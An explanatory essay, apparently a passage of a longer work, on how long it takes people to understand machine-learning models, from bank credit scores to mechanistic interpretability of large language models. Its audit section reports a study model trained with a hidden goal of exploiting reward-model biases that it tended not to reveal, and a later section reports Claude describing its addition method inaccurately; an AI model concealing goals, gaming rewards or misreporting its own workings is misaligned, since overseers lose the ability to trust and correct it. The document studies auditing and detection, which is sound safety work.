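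The tests in *XNNTab* (2025) favour more complex models. XNNTab is a neural network for data in tables, with an added component meant to make its internal features interpretable. It was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets, but only equalled logistic regression on one. On another, it was slightly less accurate than two kinds of tree ensemble. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and accuracy tests don't measure whether anyone could understand a prediction in a minute.

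*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines were the best at predicting numbers. An explainable boosting machine draws a curve for each feature, reads a value off each curve and adds the values up. With 30 features, this takes about 60 steps, or five minutes, not counting the extra terms for pairs of features that these models often include. Methods designed to find small models took much longer to train.

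### Images and text

Nearly all the evidence for simple models comes from tables in which each feature means something by itself, such as income or age. A single pixel in a photograph usually means very little. Looking at each of the million pixels in a 1,000 by 1,000 photograph for five seconds would take 58 days. A score based on only five pixels would be quick to use but almost useless.

Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks currently have an advantage on images, sound and text. They propose building networks that a person can partly understand. For example, a network might classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of pictures it has seen before, and show the user the closest matches. They report that such networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones, even on difficult image tests.

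A user could judge within a minute whether a few matches make sense, but she could not work out by hand why the network rated two beaks as similar. This design therefore shows her part of the model's reasoning, and she has to trust the rest. That may still be better than a map of the pixels that most affected the result. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) reports that Rudin and colleagues compare such a map to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the back garden but doesn't explain how.

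Leblanc thinks simple models can benefit from explanations too, so people are wrong to treat the two as alternatives. A points score does not directly show a refused applicant what to change. A program can list the smallest changes that would get her a loan, and a clerk can check each suggestion against the score in 50 seconds. With a complex model, the clerk can still check a suggestion by running the model again, but she can't see for herself why the change works.

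### A simple model with marked exceptions

Rüping proposed a design between the two, which he called a global-plus-local model. A simple *global* model makes most decisions, and more complex *local* models take over in a few marked regions. The global model and the descriptions of the regions have to be readable, but the local models don't. The user also sets a limit *τ*, which must be less than one half, and requires that

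probability that a case falls in any marked region < *τ*

Suppose the bank keeps its five-item score but uses the complex model for anyone whose income has changed by more than half in the past year, which is 100 applicants in every thousand. If the score would make 45 mistakes about these applicants and the complex model makes 20, the combined system makes 155 mistakes per thousand instead of 180. Its accuracy is 84.5 per cent, a little more than halfway from the score's accuracy to the complex model's.

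The clerk first looks up the change in income and compares it with the limit, which takes ten seconds. For 900 applicants, she then works through the score, which brings the total to exactly one minute per applicant. For the other 100, she knows after ten seconds that the score does not apply. The surrogate was also wrong about 100 decisions, but the clerk had to work through it each time to find out which ones.

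Rüping tried the design on 1,885 songs he had rated himself. The global model used ten keywords from other people's reviews, including "groove", "smooth" and "jazzy". It was 62.4 per cent accurate, compared with 67.0 per cent for the complex model and 64.9 per cent for the combination.

The experiment also showed how the guarantee can fail. Rüping had set *τ* at 5 per cent, but the combined system disagreed with the global model on 14.7 per cent of songs. Few reviews contained any of the words that defined the regions. Many different songs therefore looked the same, and the regions included too many of them. When he halved *τ*, the combined system was no more accurate than the global model alone. A bank would therefore need to test the marked regions on new applications to see how many cases they cover.

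The design works best when the complex model's advantage is concentrated in a few groups that are easy to describe. If its 40 extra correct decisions were spread evenly over all applicants, a region containing a tenth of the applicants would recover only about four. Describing a complicated region would also use up the time the clerk needs for the score.

### When to choose each

A simple model is the better choice if people can understand it within the time limit and it is about as accurate as the best complex model. Accuracy is most likely to be similar on tables of meaningful features, particularly when there isn't much data. The bank should compare the models' accuracy on its own applications, including scores short enough for its clerks to use. If the clerks have time for only six items, a good result from logistic regression with 20 features doesn't show that a six-item score would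 be accurate enough.

A simple model can also be worth some loss of accuracy when people need to know exactly how a system makes decisions. If a regulator wants proof that a bank never treats a missed payment as an advantage, the five-item score is enough, because it always subtracts three points for a missed payment. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity cannot provide that proof, because a missed payment may help applicants in the 10 per cent of cases where the surrogate and the original model disagree.

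A complex model with an explanation makes more sense when accuracy matters much more than an exact account of the model, or when no readable model is nearly as accurate, as with most images and text. The explanation should then serve a purpose it can achieve within the time limit, such as helping a user check the answer. The bank should measure the surrogate's accuracy as well as its fidelity. If the surrogate is almost as accurate as the complex model, the bank may not need the complex model.

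The limit may also be open to change. If clerks had 70 seconds instead of 60, the bank could use a seven-item score instead of a six-item one. The extra ten seconds would add up to about two hours and 47 minutes per thousand applications. If the seventh item prevented 15 mistakes per thousand, the clerks would spend about eleven extra minutes for each mistake prevented.

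## How long does it take to understand a large language model, and can AI systems do the work?

Researchers can sometimes explain in an hour or two why a large language model gave a particular short answer. By comparison, a clerk would need about 2,200 years to calculate a single token by hand with a 7-billion-parameter model. But each explanation covers only one answer and leaves out most of the calculation, and for most prompts (the texts that users give the model) researchers don't find a satisfying explanation. This field, called *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to work out what a trained network computes internally and describe it in terms people can understand.

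### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A network's individual units, or neurons, are hard to interpret individually because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts must share them. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the first. The second network has many more units, but only a few are active at a time, and each is more likely to correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers call these units *features*. They are internal to the network, unlike the features of a loan application, which are inputs.

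Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the company Anthropic. Their replacement network had 30 million features. To explain one answer, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how features influence each other and the output:

1. A program runs the prompt through the replacement network and records which features are active.
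2. It calculates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. It removes the features and connections that contributed little.
4. A person groups the remaining features by meaning and draws a simplified diagram.
5. The researchers test the diagram by suppressing or activating features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

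One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph is therefore good for predicting the model's behaviour, at least for questions of this kind.

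The replacement network is itself a post-hoc explanation, with its own errors. Lindsey and colleagues add correction terms to the graph wherever the replacement network's activity differs from the original model's, but nobody can interpret these terms. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in full, also doesn't explain why the model's *attention* components, which control how much information passes from one word to another, pass the amounts they do. It copies those amounts from the original model.

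### Hours for a single answer

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot the main mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* repeats a similar estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Its author had earlier spent several days annotating printouts of a model's internal activity by hand.

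These figures don't include failed attempts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. If every attempt takes two hours, that is about eight hours of work per success. They say even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Long answers are a bigger problem. A graph normally traces the choice of one token, so a 200-token reply could need 200 graphs. At two hours each, they would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and 5,000 tokens would take about five working years. Nobody would trace every token, because many need no explanation, but somebody has to decide which ones do. Anthropic expects longer texts to require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

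More time would not fix every failed attempt. If an answer depends on why the model took information from one word and not another, studying the graph for longer won't help, because the graph doesn't include the reason. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that tries to supply this missing reason by looking for the signals that cause attention between two words. It uses a single run of the model and no replacement network.

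### When a newer model arrives

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it in late March 2025. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Suppose a researcher has seven weeks to study a model before a newer one overtakes it. At 40 hours a week and two hours per prompt, she can study 140 prompts, and at the same success rate she will get satisfying insight into about 35. Ten researchers could get such insight into about 350. The new model then needs its own replacement network before anyone can draw a graph of it.

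Some of what researchers learn about one model would probably still apply to another. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features whether a question is in English, French or Chinese. A smaller model also shares features between languages, but the proportion is less than half that of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have understood the general mechanism but underestimated how much the larger one relies on it.

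A model can also stay in use after a more capable one overtakes it. If a bank keeps the same language model for three years, its auditors' findings about that model are useful throughout that time, whatever other companies release. The seven-week limit matters more to people who want to understand the most capable models before millions of people use them.

### What an audit can rule out

An auditor usually has a narrower question than how the whole model works, such as whether it has a goal that its developers didn't intend. To study this, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude with a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but Anthropic reports that researchers using interpretability methods still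 found features for pursuing it.

Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for this model. One of the reward models' biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Several stronger paths ran through ordinary cooking features, such as ones for herbs, so training had apparently also given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Still, when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". An auditor who attributed the original answer to the model's hidden goal would be partly right, but would probably have stopped investigating too early.

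They were also surprised that the bias features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even ones unrelated to the biases. This is encouraging for auditors, who may not need to guess which prompt will trigger a hidden goal.

An audit that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a significant chance that their methods would miss an important problem, so a clean result should change people's opinion of a model only a little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and her method would find such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability falls only to

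(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7 per cent

If her method would find the goal 95 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

Ten clean audits with the weaker method would also bring the probability down to about 0.6 per cent, but only if each audit had an independent chance of finding the goal. If the method misses the goal because it cannot detect anything in a certain part of the model, it will miss it all ten times. The auditor will then have spent ten times as long and learned little more than she did from the first audit.

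### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also try to save time by making the network simpler. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

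The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a set standard. They removed a part by fixing its activity at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary ("dense") networks that predicted code about equally well. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

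The simplest circuit they describe closes a string of text with the correct quotation mark. In Python, a string must end with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention component finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

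At five seconds each, a person could look at all 21 of these in under two minutes. But the researchers spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple. In that time, they removed unnecessary parts that their program had left in, worked out what the remaining parts did, and ran experiments to test their descriptions. If a working day is eight hours, understanding the circuit took more than 250 times as long as looking at it. A short path through a decision tree takes much less work to understand because each test already has a meaningful label.

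The day's work can reveal when a model will make mistakes, as another circuit shows. This circuit has to decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the model will treat it as a simple list.

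Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then found it in the full model and in dense models of similar capability. Their prediction didn't depend on the mistake appearing in the training data, so this is good evidence that they understood why the model behaved as it did, and that studying a readable model can teach people something about unreadable ones.

However, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense networks of similar capability. If training a dense model costs $1 million, training an equally capable sparse one might cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The bank loses some accuracy by using a readable points score,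 whereas the developer of a sparse network could in principle keep the capability by using more computing. At the largest sizes, nobody can afford that much computing.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for mechanisms that also occur in larger networks. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with connections called *bridges* that translate between their internal activity. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect.

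A bridged model is again a post-hoc explanation, so its fidelity to the original model matters. A developer might still accept the cost of training one for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing how well researchers understand a network by having them use that understanding to prove that the network is accurate. Anyone can prove this without understanding the network, by running it on every possible input. Someone who knows how it works should be able to skip most of the inputs, so a shorter proof is a sign of better understanding.

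They tested the idea on 151 very small networks trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks give much more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most attention. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 63 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as 53.

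Here are three of their proofs, with the time each calculation would take at five seconds per operation. The last column is the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Time by hand | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 22 million years | 99.9% |
| Use the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | about 2²⁵ | 5.3 years | 95.3% |
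| Use more of what is known about the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 121 days | 70.2% |

The networks are 99.9 per cent accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the explanation is incomplete. A real network has many small irregularities that don't fit the description "attend to the largest number and copy it". A proof that skips these details has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. For example, a hundred independent errors of plus or minus 1 usually add up to around 10 in either direction, but a proof that doesn't examine them has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to short proofs.

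*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, which is an advantage over asking whether it sounds right. But the length of a proof doesn't measure how long a person needs to understand the network. A person can learn in ten seconds that the network copies the number with the most attention, and the 121-day proof measures the additional work needed to turn this knowledge into a guarantee.

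Researchers also had to write the proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, a program could build such a proof from a replacement network that covers several layers at once. Every interaction between features adds to the error, so the method works best when features act separately. In one small model that writes stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 10 per cent of what the replacement network had achieved in the layer under study. The figure rose to about 63 per cent after the researchers trained the replacement network to avoid interactions. The method still does not give useful guarantees for a whole model, and the paper describes it as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

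### Can anyone understand a whole language model?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the optimists. His *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, gives the company's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites his longer estimate of five to ten years to understand the inside of models reliably, and notes that some forecasters expect AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027.

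The two estimates may not conflict. A method could detect most problems without explaining most of what a model does, just as an auditor could learn that a bank's model treats some missed payments as an advantage without understanding the rest of the model. But detecting most problems is a weak standard if the ones missed are those a model hides best. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though its author admits to once believing it was.

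In their 2025 commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott worry that systems this complex may not compress into terms a person can understand. Some mechanistic interpretability researchers take the possibility seriously. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was the complexity of the mechanisms, even behind simple answers. They say only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" would describe those mechanisms faithfully.

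These results don't settle the question, because new concepts might still shorten the description. So far, they fit fairly well with the view that networks are a mixture of mechanisms with short explanations and irregularities without them. The Dallas and bracket examples show that trained networks contain some mechanisms with short explanations, but even the tiny networks that pick the largest number contain irregularities that nobody has explained. If larger networks have proportionally more irregularities, people might understand thousands of their mechanisms and still be unable to guarantee much about their behaviour.

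Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team no longer tries to understand models completely. It now works on measurable tasks connected with specific safety goals. One of his reasons was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which a simple method that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction was more effective than more complex methods.

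The team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out. It also advises them to "time box" open-ended exploration, which means deciding in advance how long to spend on it. When the time runs out, they should stop and check whether their work is useful. This limit applies to the researchers' work, and reaching it doesn't imply that the model is impossible to understand.

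Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, puts numbers on the more modest aim of identifying 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time, and relying on other methods for the rest. If the method found nothing in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, it would catch a given concept about 81 per cent of the time. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing a harmful plan on all three of three separate occasions would be under 1 per cent. They may not be independent, because the method could miss a concept every time if it has no feature for it.

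### What AI systems can take over

Much of the work in these studies is repetitive, and an AI system can do it day and night. Programs already label features by summarising the texts that activate them. Anthropic released its graph-drawing software in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so anyone can now produce graphs for several openly available models. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate the next step, which is grouping the features. Its program suggests concepts, measures how each feature responds to prompts about them, and groups features that respond in similar ways.

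Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how reliable such descriptions are. Their program sets a single weight to zero and records where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking", which the program then tests.

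Suppose removing a weight increases the model's prediction error by 10 units. Putting the weight back only where the rule applies removes 8 of those units, and putting it back only where the rule doesn't apply removes 1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that applies everywhere would always pass.

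The table shows the share of nonzero weights for which the program found a passing rule. The strict test uses ten new text samples and requires the rule to pass reliably on average.

| Model | Same text | Strict test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
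| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia-70m, the program seemed to explain about one weight in eight, but only about one in thirty of those explanations passed the strict test. Someone reading the rules alongside the passages they were derived from would have had little reason to doubt them. The program did much better on sparse models, but still failed to explain at least 85 per cent of their nonzero weights. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

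Suppose instead that an AI system could describe every part of a large model correctly. Reading the descriptions of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 30 million features, at five seconds each, would take almost five years. Reading one description for each weight of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 1,100 years, half as long as calculating a token by hand. The reader would then have an explanation of each part, but not of how the parts work together.

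So the AI system also has to summarise its findings, perhaps several times, until the reader has time to read them. Each summary leaves things out and can introduce mistakes. The final report is a post-hoc explanation of a post-hoc explanation, and its fidelity to the original model may be low even if every stage is fairly good. If there are four stages and each preserves 90 per cent of the accuracy of the one before, only about 66 per cent of the final report may be accurate.

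### Explanations in conversation

A single report written for every reader will be too long for some and too short for others. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models explain themselves, or other things they know, in a conversation. The model keeps track of what the user understands and adapts its explanations. For example, if a user says she doesn't know what gravitational waves are, the model can explain them before relying on the concept. The user's understanding of how the model works should also improve.

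This could save a lot of time. An auditor who knows statistics but not neural networks could skip half of a standard report and ask about the other half. This would also help her form larger chunks.

A helpful explanation can also be false. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the method that children learn at school, which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had actually used two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit. Claude's explanation was clear, familiar and quick to read, but wrong about the calculation. The model had probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote.

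*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the course of the conversation. Two auditors who ask different follow-up questions may get different accounts of the same model, and neither can easily repeat the other's investigation. With a fixed report, they could at least debate the same text.

### Checking the report

The person who receives an AI system's findings still has to decide whether to believe them, but she can sometimes check a finding much faster than she could have produced it. If the AI system reports that a model uses Texas features to reach the answer "Austin", she can have those features replaced with California ones and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento". She can do this without trusting the AI system or knowing how it found the features.

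If interpreting a graph takes two hours and checking a proposed interpretation takes 20 minutes, then by the earlier formula, checking an AI system's proposal saves time on average as long as the system is right more than one time in six. But one successful swap doesn't rule out other paths, such as the direct one from Dallas to Austin.

Findings can also fail to hold when the wording changes. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms in sentences given to five families of language models. Even small changes could alter many of the most active features in the replacement networks, and with them the explanation. Some of this instability probably comes from the models themselves, since the main model they tested also changed its next-token prediction after about a fifth of the smallest changes. They could train replacement networks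 to follow a model much more closely, but the active features remained unstable. A careful reader would therefore want each finding tested on several versions of the same prompt, which takes more time.

She can save some of this time by sampling. Suppose an AI system reports 100 findings about a model, and each takes her half an hour to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours, but checking 20 at random would take only ten. If 13 or more of the 100 were wrong, the chance that all 20 would pass would be less than 5 per cent, so if they all pass, she has good evidence that most of the report is accurate.

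She cannot find out what the AI system left out by checking a sample of its findings. A report with 100 true findings may omit the hidden goal she was looking for, and she would notice only by investigating the model herself, which is the work she was trying to avoid. The AI system's developers could test it on models in which people have planted hidden goals. If it found 45 out of 50, she would have some reason to rely on it without following its analysis, much as the clinicians learned to rely on the sepsis alerts without understanding the model behind them. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident in training, and the developers would have to repeat the test whenever the AI system or the models it investigates changed.
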